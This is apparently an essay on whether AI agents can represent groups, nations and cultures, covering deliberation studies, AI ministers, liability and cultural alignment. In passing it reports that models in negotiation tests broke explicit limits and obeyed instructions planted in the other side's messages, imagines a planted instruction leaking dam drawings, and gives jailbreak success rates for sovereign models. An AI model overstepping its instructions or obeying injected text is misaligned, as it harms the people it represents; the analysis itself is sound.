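The results would be weak evidence, because a person can answer hundreds of test questions in a week, while a country may face a dozen such decisions in a year and change its mind after an election. The comparison also works only while the cabinet still makes these decisions itself. If the ministry likes the results and lets the AI take over, the cabinet will lose practice. After ten years, nobody will know what it would have done, so nobody will be able to tell whether the AI still represents the country.

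### Reading, correcting and withdrawing what the AI has done

Nobody can check a hypothetical decision in daily work, so the people an AI represents need some control over what it actually does. Low and colleagues built such control into Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views and joins debates while she is away. In each debate it writes an opinion for her and ranks the statements the agents have proposed, and the site uses all the rankings to choose a winning statement. She can read what the agent did in her name and edit it, tell the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. The site recalculates the result after any change.

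By May 2026, 91 people had submitted an opinion through an agent the site hosted. Only eight had ever revised one, even though a weekly email showed each user a recent action by her agent, chosen because it might have misrepresented her.

Some evidence suggests that the agents did not always give their users' own views, though the other 83 may have been content. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled one another more (average similarity 0.745) than opinions written after the agent had interviewed its user on the topic (0.649), though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own leanings fill the gaps in its information about the user, but their data do not establish this.

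A group's AI would be harder to monitor than one person's. Hardly anyone corrects their Habermolt agent, even though it speaks only for them. When one AI speaks for two million people, each of them can assume that someone else is reading the letters. The ministry would have to assign someone to inspect the letters and let the villages read them too.

Mistakes are also harder for a country to correct. When a Habermolt user edits an opinion, the site updates the result and little is lost. The neighbour, however, may have started building by the time the ministry notices a mistake, so an official has to catch it before the letter goes out. Even on Habermolt, correcting the agent's notes changes only what it does next. Its old contributions stay as they are unless the user finds and edits each one, and Low and colleagues point out that this burden grows with the agent's activity. An edit also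 doesn't show whether the user is correcting her agent or has changed her mind. The neighbour would want to know which it was, since it may forgive a clerical error more readily than a broken promise.

To stop using the AI, the ministry must be able to switch it off and must still employ people who know the river and can write the next letter themselves. If it has let those people go, its only alternative is to send no letter, so it will probably put up with a lot from the AI.

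### 746 people and the agents that spoke for them

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, tested whether 746 Americans would accept an AI that argued on their behalf. Participants divided imaginary budgets among four priorities in AI policy. On privacy, for example, they could spend on limits to government surveillance or on people's ownership of their data. Each participant tried three procedures in random order. In one, they argued for their own priorities in a discussion. In another, they gave an interview and an AI agent argued for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and then wrote the budget alone. The other people in every discussion were fictional characters played by AI.

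Participants preferred having their own agent to having one AI decide for everybody, but most would rather have spoken for themselves. On a ten-point scale, they rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The agents therefore recovered 0.8 of the 1.5-point gap between the single AI and direct discussion, or just over half. Anthis and colleagues report higher figures, 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each procedure. Some participants praised their agents' accuracy, while one felt that hers had been "steamrolled".

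People also changed their minds slightly more when they took part themselves. Participants shifted 15.4 percentage points of their own budgets after a direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, but it suggests that groups that delegate may lose some opportunity to reconsider their views. An official who spends a week arguing with the neighbour's engineers may be more likely to see the river differently than one who reads the AI's summary.

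The same team ran 5,947 further deliberations in which AI also played the people whom the agents represented. An agent had more influence on the final budget if its person had told it to write long messages or to be less cooperative. Agents also had more influence when they spoke late in the round or stated preferences in figures. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents built on any of the four other models, and those built on Mistral Large had less.

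In a repeat of the experiment with Google's Gemini models, the final budget was 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes, on a 100-point scale, when she had an agent than when she didn't. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points. At that rate, ninety extra words per message would add about half as much as having an agent.

This is a defect by the standard of digital representation, because a person of few words gets a different result than she would have got in person. If each riverside village sent an agent to the river council, the village with the wordiest agent or the best model might get more water, even though nobody had decided that it should.

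All the agents in the study represented individuals. Anthis and colleagues mention communities and organisations as possible principals, and in their closing survey they asked participants how far they would trust agents to represent such groups. But no participant had seen an agent do this, so the answers could only measure expectations. Sharing an agent with a whole country is also very different from having one's own. An agent that spoke for all 746 people would have had to settle their disagreements before it spoke, much as the single AI did, and they liked the single-AI procedure least.

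### A spokesperson, an adviser and a minister

Some governments have already given AI an official role. In May 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, a computer-generated woman who reads out statements on consular matters. Officials write and check the words, and AI supplies the face and voice, so it extends the ministry's agency about as much as a loudspeaker would. The ministry decides what Victoria Shi announces and answers for it as it would for a press release. The figure is a mask in Runciman's sense, but viewers can find out who is behind it.

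In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National AI System would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Its announced tasks were to analyse decisions as ministers made them and to give technical advice. Under this arrangement the ministers make the decisions and answer to the country's rulers for them.

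An AI adviser without a vote can still replace a cabinet's judgment. If ministers habitually adopted its analysis without thinking it through, the minutes would record the decisions as theirs. Whether this happens depends on how ministers use the advice, which outsiders cannot tell from the system's title.

Albania appeared to go much further. In September 2025 its parliament approved a government with Diella, a former chatbot that had helped citizens use a state website, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Edi Rama gave Diella a role in public procurement. In a recorded speech to parliament, its avatar promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption.

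A year later, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), the head of the public procurement agency said that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. Nobody had named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition had taken the question to the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors had charged the director of AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, in an investigation into rigged tenders, though there was no sign that anybody had used Diella for the alleged fraud.

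The government is still pursuing the plan. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set the following autumn as the target for bringing AI into procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promises that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. If that happens, the process would meet the condition of inspection.

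Diella's part in presenting the reform was a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. On this evidence, Diella has so far been more like Victoria Shi than a minister. People still run Albania's tenders, but the country has given an AI a decision maker's title before settling who would answer for its decisions.

### When nobody is fully to blame

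If Diella began awarding contracts and gave one to the wrong firm, Albania might face what philosophers call a responsibility gap. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, following Johannes Himmelreich, defines this as a case in which something that can act, but that we do not hold responsible, does something for which a normal person would be responsible, and nobody else is fully responsible for it.

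The problem is older than AI. List recalls the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the courts held nobody as responsible as the disaster seemed to warrant.

Suppose the ministry's AI accepts the neighbour's terms and the delta's fish fail to spawn. On List's account, people are responsible for what an AI does only to the extent that they operated, authorised or designed it. The official on duty may have followed the rules, the minister may have approved the system on good advice, and the developers may have tested it carefully. Each may deserve a little blame, but their combined blame may be less than we would assign to an ambassador who had accepted the same terms.

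List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the AI or at least its legal representatives are fit to be held responsible. To be fit, an agent must be able to make moral judgments and respond to them, have the information those judgments require, and control its choice. List sees no reason in principle why an AI could not meet these conditions one day. Until then, he would consider strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. He wants to stop people from pleading that "the algorithm did it" after they hand a risky decision to a machine.

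A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, rejects both parts of the proposal. Demanding moral AI could keep useful systems off the market, such as diagnostic tools that make fewer mistakes than doctors. Strict liability closes the gap by holding someone legally responsible for more than they are morally responsible for. That may be tolerable when the harm comes from a bad batch of food, but the reply finds no case where the law does this for harm on the scale of a mistaken military strike. If the aim is to compensate victims, no-fault insurance could do that, at least in medicine.

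The reply also gives a reason to doubt that AI needs its own liability rule. Some people in a company have agreed to take legal responsibility for what the company does, and the most plausible liability rule for AI would hold them responsible for the company's AI as well.

This last objection makes List's proposal easier to accept in the river country's case. A state can already weigh moral reasons, gather information and control its offices, so it can be the responsible party that List asks for. It also chose to negotiate by machine, so it has little reason to call it unfair if it has to pay. But the fishermen's taxes would fund part of their own compensation, and compensation alone would not give them anyone to question. The ministry should therefore also name an official who has to explain the AI's decisions and has the power to stop them. The delta has no such organisation. Only the foundation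 in the capital could answer for the Voice's letters, which is another reason to regard them as the foundation's.

### When a state answers for its machine

International law has rules for attributing conduct to a state, so other countries need not wait for philosophers to close the gap. The UN's International Law Commission set them out in 2001 in its articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including ministries, courts and officials of every rank, and of other bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct it later adopts as its own.

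The commission did not write these rules with AI negotiators in mind, and lawyers can argue about whether an AI could itself be an organ of the state. That question hardly matters for a letter from the foreign ministry, because the ministry is certainly an organ and chose to use the AI.

Article 7 also attributes to a state the conduct of an organ acting in its official capacity, even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys its instructions. If a treaty obliged the river country to keep the neighbour's dam drawings secret, and the AI passed them to a contractor although the ministry had forbidden it, the country would very probably have to answer for the breach. The models in Liu's tests often overstepped their instructions, and a state that relied on a similar model would bear the consequences abroad. A state is responsible for conduct attributed to it only if that conduct breaches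 an obligation, and whether a letter from an AI can create a new obligation depends on who authorised it.

An AI that follows an outsider's orders is a harder case. In some of Liu's scenarios, the other side's message contained an instruction, such as to reveal private information, and the models obeyed in 5% to 57% of these cases. If a third country planted such an instruction in a technical report and the AI then published the drawings, the act would look more like the third country's than the river country's. A tribunal might still blame the river country for guarding the drawings badly. If the neighbour had planted the instruction, it would be complaining about something it had caused.

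These rules protect outsiders by not making them find out how a ministry reached its decision. So a state's legal responsibility for its AI is not evidence that the AI extends the state's agency. A country whose cabinet had not discussed the river for ten years would be just as liable for the AI's letters as one whose ministers had argued over every line.

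## Whether an AI can carry a culture's way of acting

The river country's minister wanted the AI's letters written "in our way". The third premise of the case is that a group has a way of acting and that an AI can carry it. But people who grew up in the same country may have less in common than its politicians suppose, and a model that describes a custom perfectly may still not follow it.

### Culture as a national average

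The anthropologists Alfred Kroeber and Clyde Kluckhohn had found 164 definitions of "culture" by 1952, according to *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes five concepts of culture that dominate political philosophy today, several of which one person can hold at once. An engineer has to be more selective, because the definition determines whether she needs to survey people about their values or observe their customs.

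Surveys are much easier to put into a machine. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, made them the standard tool with a book published in 1980. *Cultures and Persons* explains that he and later researchers put the same questions to people in many countries, averaged the answers within each country, and looked for questions whose averages rose and fell together. Each cluster became a "dimension", such as individualism, on which they scored every country. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel did something similar with the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that researchers have repeated around the world since 1981. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* describes their map, which places each country by two scores. One score runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones, and the other runs from a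 concern with economic and physical security to one with self-expression.

A country's scores for cultural values, which a ministry could quickly add to an AI's instructions, leave out most of the differences between people. Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. Hofstede acknowledged that a person's country accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in answers to his survey. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to talk about the cultures of professions and social classes than those of countries. People within a country also differ over what a value means in practice. When researchers asked for everyday examples of particular values, the answers usually varied more within countries than between them, according to *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities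 in Human Value Instantiation*.

### Two countries on a ten-point scale

Suppose a survey asks people in the river country and its neighbour how far a government should go to avoid an open quarrel, from 1 (not far at all) to 10 (as far as it can). The average answer is 6 in the river country and 4 in its neighbour. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the average, is 2.5 in both countries. Most commentators would call the river country conciliatory and its neighbour blunt.

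Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the variance within each country is 2.5², or 6.25. If the populations are equal, the joint average is 5, and each country's average lies one point away from it. The variance between the countries is therefore 1² = 1, and its share of the total is

1 / (1 + 6.25) ≈ 14%

That is a realistic figure, since an earlier analysis by two of the same researchers put the share between countries at 10% to 30%.

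If we pick one person at random from each country, the gap between their answers averages 2 points, with a standard deviation of √(6.25 + 6.25), or about 3.5. If the answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the person from the blunt country is the more conciliatory one in about 29% of such pairs.

An AI that always gives its country's average would answer 6 for everybody in the river country. Its answers would be off by about 2 points on average, which is as large as the gap between the two countries' averages. An imported AI that always answered 4, the neighbour's average, would be off by about 2.6 points. Using the national average instead of the foreign one therefore removes less than a quarter of the error. About a third of the river country's people are closer to the neighbour's average than to their own.

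An average can also hide a split. Perhaps everyone in the capital answers 8 or 9, because they want the electricity, while everyone in the delta answers 3 or 4. If the two groups are the same size, the average is still 6 and the standard deviation is still about 2.5, but an AI that answered 6 would be taking a position that nobody in the country holds.

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend national averages in *On “Nationology”*. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so it is a mistake to judge it by differences between individuals. They appeal to the "miracle of aggregation", by which individual quirks cancel out in a large sample and leave a nation's central tendency. The example supports this point. If one compares the averages of 25 people from each country instead of single individuals, the blunt country appears more conciliatory only about once in 430 tries.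 Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* that comparing societies and comparing the minds of individuals are different projects.

This defence helps the minister more than it helps a farmer. An AI that advises individual farmers will often misjudge them if it treats each one as the average citizen. The minister's AI writes to a neighbour for the whole country, so large differences among citizens don't by themselves show that it has nothing to express. But it can't work out from an average of 6 whether to accept two dry seasons, or whom to ask before it replies. The average shows only which way citizens lean, and the river council's vote on sanctions showed that even complete knowledge of people's opinions may not be enough to determine a group's decision.

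### Culture as practice and argument

Clifford Geertz, an American anthropologist, looked for culture in public conduct rather than in private opinions. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a wink and a twitch are the same movement of the eyelid, but people who share certain conventions take a wink as a signal. Geertz wanted anthropologists to write "thick description", which explains what an act means to the people involved as well as what they physically did.

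*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells Clifford Geertz's best-known case, the cockfights of Bali. The owners of two birds would bet equal sums at even odds when one bird was plainly outmatched, and a man might stake a large part of his yearly income. This was a foolish way to make money, but the men were displaying loyalties and saving face. A model that learned Balinese values from the betting records alone might attribute the bets to poor arithmetic.

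An AI could get the river country's custom of hearing the villages wrong in the same way. Suppose the custom is that someone from the ministry travels to the delta, sits down with the villagers and stays for as long as they want to talk. If the AI instead sends every headman a short form about the reservoir, due on Friday, the villagers may feel that this is the opposite of a hearing, even if every headman returns the form. The ministry's archive might not help the AI learn the custom, since officials rarely record details such as staying for a meal.

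Members of a culture also disagree about what their customs mean. Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher, holds that cultures are "constituted through contested practices". One village may say that the hearing gives it a veto, another may call it a courtesy, and officials in the capital may call it an old habit they could drop. Kwame Anthony Appiah, another philosopher, stresses how much cultures take from outsiders. The printed cloth that many people regard as traditionally West African came from Javanese batik, which Dutch merchants sold in West Africa in the nineteenth century.

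These observations lead to the charge of essentialism, which critics level at anyone who wants to preserve or represent a culture. As Patten (2011) explains in *Rethinking Culture*, an essentialist identifies a group by some property that all its members have and nobody else has. But people in any large group differ in their beliefs and values, and they share many of them with outsiders. Patten considers a looser test, which requires members to hold only enough items from a long list. A high threshold would exclude people who plainly belong, while a low one would let in foreigners. An AI builder using a checklist of twenty national traits would have the same problem.

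Essentialism can also harm people. *Cultural Negotiations* warns that a policy meant to protect a culture can impose an artificial identity on its members and suppress dissent among them. Suppose a young official from the delta writes a blunt first letter to the neighbour, and the ministry's AI marks it as "not in our manner" and offers a softer version. She is as much a citizen as the people who wrote the old letters, and the country's manner might have changed if her letter had gone out.

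Patten puts the critics' case as a dilemma. The idea that a culture has a fixed essence is false and dangerous, but if a culture is fluid and full of disagreement, nobody can say which culture a policy is supposed to protect. A builder of cultural AI faces the same choice. She must either train the model on a caricature or admit that she has no target for the training.

Patten argues that people share a culture when the same formative conditions have shaped them. Two sisters from one delta village, a believer and an atheist, share a culture because the same school, festivals and family quarrels formed them both, even if they agree about nothing. This account allows for disagreement and borrowing while explaining how the delta differs from the capital. William James Booth objected that the account begs the question, has unwelcome implications and fails to explain an important case. In *Cultural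 Preservation and Liberal Values*, Patten (2013) answered that all three objections fail.

Even if Patten is right, his account is little help to an AI builder. It shows that the delta has a culture, but people with the same upbringing can act in opposite ways, as the sisters do, so an AI can't use a shared past to decide whether to accept the reservoir.

Institutions are more promising. An official who thinks the hearings waste time still holds them, because that is how the ministry answers letters about water. The practice doesn't depend on what the average citizen values, and it can survive much disagreement about its meaning. So an organised group can have a way of acting without a national character. The premise is much easier to defend when "our way" means practices like these, which people can name and someone has the power to change, than when it means the spirit of a people.

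### Where engineers can put a culture

Engineers can put customs and values into a model at several points, and each suits some parts of "our way" better than others.

The training text has the deepest influence because it supplies most of the model's knowledge. English made up roughly 92% to 95% of this text for GPT-3 and Llama 3, both American models. For Param 1, a model with 2.9 billion parameters from India's BharatGen project, 25% of the training text was in Indian languages, compared with about 0.01% for large mainstream models, according to *Aligning AI with Culture* in Communications of the ACM. Training from scratch on a better mixture gives a model words, stories and associations that later adjustments may not supply. It can't give the model anything that people never wrote down, such as the river country's understanding about the spawning months.

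Text in a language does not always carry that language's culture. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Tarek Naous and others that found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic, possibly because people write a great deal in Arabic about Western films, football and politics.

Fine-tuning on the ministry's letters would teach a model their tone and the kinds of decisions they usually announce. It would also teach the ministry's bad habits, since nothing in a letter shows which sentences its writers later regretted. It may add less knowledge than hoped. Chae and colleagues cite a Korean study which found that using a larger model or training further on Korean text did not necessarily improve knowledge of the language and culture.

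A reward model lets people shape an AI's behaviour without writing any letters themselves. Villagers read pairs of draft replies and choose the better one. The reward model learns to predict their choices, and engineers train the main model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This can capture judgments that people make easily but find hard to put into words, such as whether a refusal sounds insulting. But the score is a single number, so if 60% of the raters prefer drafts that favour the electricity and 40% prefer drafts that favour the fish, a model that pursues only the highest score will favour the electricity nearly every time. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, add that such ratings are hard to organise and agree on at a large scale, and that the results can become unpredictable as norms change.

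Engineers can also steer a model while it runs. Inside the model, each stretch of text becomes a long list of numbers, h. The engineers feed in deferential letters and blunt ones, average h over each kind, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, v. While the model writes, they replace h with

h + αv

where α sets how hard they push towards deference. This needs no retraining, but it does require skilled staff and access to the model's internals, which companies that sell only a chat service don't give. It also suits a tone better than a procedure. Writing more deferentially is a matter of degree, whereas visiting the villages before replying is a step that the AI either takes or skips.

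The ministry could also put the rule about the villages in the model's instructions, or let the model look up customs in a library. Mukherjee and Mathew report that such methods are moderately successful but often fail in new situations and leave the model's underlying cultural defaults in place. An AI with a rule about letters about water may not apply it to a letter about riverbed gravel, although any official would know that the villages care about the gravel too.

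Mukherjee and Mathew prefer a constitution, which is a set of written principles. In the method they favour, from the American company Anthropic, a model rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, and another model grades answers for further training. If native speakers and local experts write the principles, the values are written down for people to read and dispute. Mistakes also become easier to trace. When a model lets through a word that only people who know the caste system would recognise as an insult, its makers can check whether it failed to recognise the word or recognised it and ignored the principle. Mukherjee and Mathew are practitioners making a proposal, and they report no experiment that compares the methods. Like any set of written rules, a constitution is also limited to what people can put into words.

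Some customs are best enforced outside the model. The ministry could write a few lines of ordinary software that lock the send button until an official has recorded a visit to every village. The AI then couldn't skip the hearings, no matter how it had learned to write. The more of "our way" consists of steps like this, the less it matters whether the model has absorbed the culture.

### The Seoul study of home-grown models

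Many governments assume that a domestic model will understand their culture better than a foreign one. Chae and colleagues at Seoul National University tested this assumption in a study published in October 2025, comparing ten models in six languages. Eight were what they call sovereign models, made largely by domestic companies or institutions, with local data, as national alternatives to the dominant English-centred systems. The other two, the American models GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, were the baselines.

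The researchers first tested the models on between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions per language, taken from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. In one Korean question, the models had to identify which of four festivals was not a major holiday in the Joseon era. The researchers gave each model the exam five times and averaged its scores.

Next, 15 native speakers rated longer answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Some answers were about everyday culture, such as what a business visitor to Thailand should know about touching other people. Others continued a passage from a famous novel, such as Mo Yan's *Red Sorghum*. The table shows the exam scores and the speakers' ratings of how well the everyday answers fitted the culture.

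| Language | Home-grown model | Exam score | GPT-4o's exam score | Cultural rating | GPT-4o's cultural rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 72.7% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4% | 95.1% | 1.8 | 5.0 |

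GPT-4o beat the Korean model by 15.9 points and the Thai model by 26.9 points on questions about each model's own country. The Thai result is more striking because the questions came from a set associated with SCBX, the company that made the Thai model, Typhoon. The Norwegian comparison is less fair because Nordic-Llama3 is Swedish and covers several Nordic languages.

China's Qwen2 was the only home-grown model to beat GPT-4o on its own country's exam, but there are reasons to give that result little weight. Qwen2-7B, which is about a tenth the size of Qwen2-72B, got exactly the same score. The questions came from C-Eval, a public test, and Qwen2's makers had advertised its performance on that test, so they may have prepared their models for such questions. Chinese speakers who judged the longer answers rated GPT-4o higher.

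The Korean results give more support to the sovereign approach. HyperClovaX scored below GPT-4o on the exam but beat the large French and Chinese models by more than 14 points and the small Llama3-8B by almost 34. Korean raters found its everyday answers slightly more fluent and relevant than GPT-4o's, and they gave its continuations of a Korean novel 4.7 for cultural fit, against 4.3 for GPT-4o's. However, the study had only two or three raters per language (15 across six languages), and their agreement with one another was only fair to moderate, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance.

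Typhoon is the most useful case for judging fine-tuning because its makers built it from Llama3-8B, which was also in the study. Thai speakers rated Llama3-8B's everyday answers 1.0 for fluency, the lowest possible score, and Typhoon's 3.0. But Typhoon did no better than Llama3-8B on the exam (45.8% against 47.1%) and scored lower for cultural fit (3.0 against 3.5). The extra training apparently improved the model's written Thai but not its knowledge of Thailand.

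Chae and colleagues also tested how easily people could "jailbreak" the smaller models, or trick them into giving answers that safety training should prevent. They took ten harmful requests about crime, abuse, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history, and wrapped each one in 75 different deceptive prompts. The jailbreaks worked on Llama3-8B in 15.6% of the 750 attempts. For models from smaller companies with mainly domestic markets, the rate was between 32.2% and 73.6%. Jailbreaks worked two to three times as often on Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 as on the Llama model their makers had built them from.

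This should worry a ministry more than slightly lower scores on a history exam, because an AI that deals with outsiders will meet people who want to manipulate it. The researchers used only one method of attack, and getting a model to write hate speech is not the same as getting it to give away water. Still, further training for local relevance can evidently weaken protections the original developers built in. A government that fine-tunes a model should therefore retest its safety afterwards.

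All ten models date from about 2024, and the leading companies have replaced theirs several times since, so a government can't use these scores to decide whether to choose a national model today. But the scores do show that a domestic developer, local data and a patriotic purpose don't guarantee that a model is accurate about the country. A rich foreign company with enough data can build a more accurate one than a poorer local company.

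### Knowing, valuing and acting

Even if a model got full marks on the river country's citizenship exam, the minister would not know how it would answer the neighbour. An examiner can test the model's knowledge by asking when the spawning months fall, but the neighbour's own officials could answer that. She can test the values it expresses by asking whether a country should keep an unwritten promise that has become expensive, but a skilled diplomat could give the right answer without believing it. To test how the model acts, she can put it into a simulated negotiation in which the neighbour offers a fortune for the water during the spawning months, and see what it does.

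Nearly all the evidence from Seoul concerns knowledge. The citizenship and school exams test it, and so do most of the questions about everyday life. But a foreigner who has read a good guidebook can explain Thai etiquette without feeling bound by it. The novels required more than knowledge, but a talented writer can imitate a culture she rejects.

In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) measured the values that five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, express by asking them questions from the World Values Survey and a related European survey. The answers of all five most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told the models to answer as a person from a given country would. This brought the three newest models' answers closer to people's survey answers for 71% to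 81% of the countries and territories.

This is direct evidence of cultural bias in the models of that period, and it suggests that a sentence of instructions can correct part of it. But the comparison was with national averages, so a model could get a perfect score by always giving the average answer. A model that gives Korean answers to a questionnaire also may not make decisions as a Korean institution would. People often act against the values they report on questionnaires, and models may be no more consistent.

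Evidence of how a model acts has to come from tests in which it does something. In the negotiation experiments described earlier, models often broke explicit limits in their instructions. A custom that a model has picked up from old letters is probably even less likely to restrain it when the neighbour raises its price. But those experiments left out the leading commercial models, and none of them tested whether a model would keep a custom when breaking it was advantageous.

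In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) make the more radical argument that cultural alignment, the match between a model and a culture, exists only in particular exchanges, when a reply fits what a person meant in her situation and she can recognise that it fits. On this view, alignment isn't a property of the model. The same sentence might be polite to an elder and mocking to a friend, so a model that scores 90% on a cultural test may still give a reply that doesn't fit the next conversation. They want developers to choose a narrow context, collect detailed material about it, and then observe real exchanges as an anthropologist would.

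They are right that an exam can't settle the matter, but their argument doesn't rule out testing. If alignment appears only in exchanges, one can examine a few hundred of them. Their shorter piece, *Taming Cultural Fractals*, suggests that an AI should handle social situations about as well as an ordinary person, without needing to be completely fluent in the culture. This standard is sensible, since countries already send junior diplomats abroad who make mistakes.

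The river country could hold such a test. Retired negotiators and village headmen would read the records of fifty simulated talks, some conducted by the AI and some by junior diplomats, without knowing which were which. They would mark every place where the country's negotiator had broken a custom or missed a hint. Some talks should reward the negotiator for breaking a custom, since otherwise the test would again measure only knowledge. If the AI did as well as the diplomats, the ministry could fairly say that the AI can carry its way of negotiating over water. The result would not show how the AI would handle a border dispute or a funeral. It would also depend on the judges, because headmen and retired negotiators may disagree about what counts as a breach, and somebody would have to decide whose view prevails.

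### Whether a model would freeze a changing culture

An AI that passed the test this year might fail it in ten years. A trained model stays the same until someone alters it, while the people it speaks for change their minds, have children and lose their leaders. *Worldwide divergence of values* tracks 76 countries over time using forty questions that the World Values Survey has asked in every round. It finds that the countries' values have on the whole moved apart, which shows that national values change.

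Quebec shows how fast a culture's character can change. In the 1950s the Catholic Church ran most of the province's French-language schools and many of its hospitals. During the Quiet Revolution of the 1960s the province took over most of these tasks, and churchgoing fell steeply. Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, uses the case to distinguish a culture's character, which changed enormously, from the culture itself, which survived. Patten objects that Kymlicka never explains how to identify what survived, but the example still shows a risk for AI systems. An AI trained on Quebec's letters, sermons and schoolbooks up to 1958 would have represented its character well at the time. By 1970 the same AI would have been defending a way of life that most of its users had left behind, and it could have cited plenty of documents to show that they had departed from tradition.

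Written records such as constitutions, dictionaries and prayer books also hold old choices in place, and people amend them, reinterpret them or stop reading them. Engineers can update an AI too, and retraining a model in weeks is faster than most countries can change a constitution. But an AI could still prevent small changes, which usually begin before anyone has decided on them. A tired official leaves out the customary compliments, the neighbour doesn't mind, and after a few years nobody uses them. This can't happen if an AI writes every letter in the established manner. If the ministry later retrains it on recent letters, most of them will be the AI's own, so the retraining will use its earlier output as evidence of what the country does.

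Schmer-Galunder describes an extreme form of this loop. Experiments by Ilia Shumailov and others showed that models trained repeatedly on model-written text gradually lose the variety of the original human writing. Schmer-Galunder compares the danger to German scientific forestry, which replaced mixed woods with rows of timber trees. This produced more timber at first, but then the soil and later the forest began to fail. The comparison is imperfect, and careful engineers can keep human writing in the training text. But the rarest material would probably disappear first, including the occasional ministry letter in which somebody tried something new.

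The AI could affect the wider culture as well as the ministry. If people share a culture because the same conditions formed them, as Patten holds, an AI that schoolchildren consult about manners and history becomes one of those conditions. If it describes the river country's people as conciliatory, it may help make them so, and later surveys would then seem to confirm that the description had been accurate all along.

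A model can also change too quickly. If the ministry rents its AI from a foreign company, an update may change the tone of the country's letters overnight, even though nobody in the country wanted that. The neighbour might mistake the new tone for a deliberate signal and waste time trying to interpret it.

The ministry could keep its way of acting open to change by having officials write some of the letters themselves, and by labeling the AI's letters so that the AI doesn't later train on them as evidence of custom. It could also give each rule in the AI's constitution an expiry date. The rule about the villages would lapse after, say, five years unless the people entitled to renew it did so, and they would have to ask the villages whether a visit still counts as a hearing.

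## Who may speak for a culture through an AI

Somebody has to decide whether to keep the rule about visiting the villages when it comes up for renewal. The ministry might drop it, but the headmen would certainly want to keep it. The fourth premise of the case is that someone has the authority to make such decisions. This premise is hardest to defend when a country disagrees about its own past.

Suppose the river country fought a war against its neighbour fifty years ago. Schoolbooks in the capital call it the War of Liberation and blame the neighbour's artillery for the fires that destroyed four delta villages. Survivors say the country's own soldiers burned the villages because they suspected residents of feeding the enemy. A pupil asks the national AI who burned the villages. The neighbour's negotiators ask too, because they want to know how the country sees the war. Whoever wrote the AI's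 constitution and chose its training text has largely determined what it tells them both.

### Why resembling a people is not enough

Most theories of political representation start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defines representing people as making them present again where they are absent. Pitkin distinguished several kinds of representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* gives the test for each. The last column below applies the tests to the river country.

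| Kind | Test | An AI that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Did it get its position by a proper procedure? | One that parliament appointed, however badly it writes |
| Accountable | Can the people it represents demand reasons, correct it or remove it? | One whose letters they can read and which they can vote to switch off |
| Descriptive | Does it resemble them? | One whose answers to a survey match theirs |
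| Symbolic | Do they accept it as standing for them? | One with the voice of a singer they love |
| Substantive | Does it serve their interests? | One that gets them more water |

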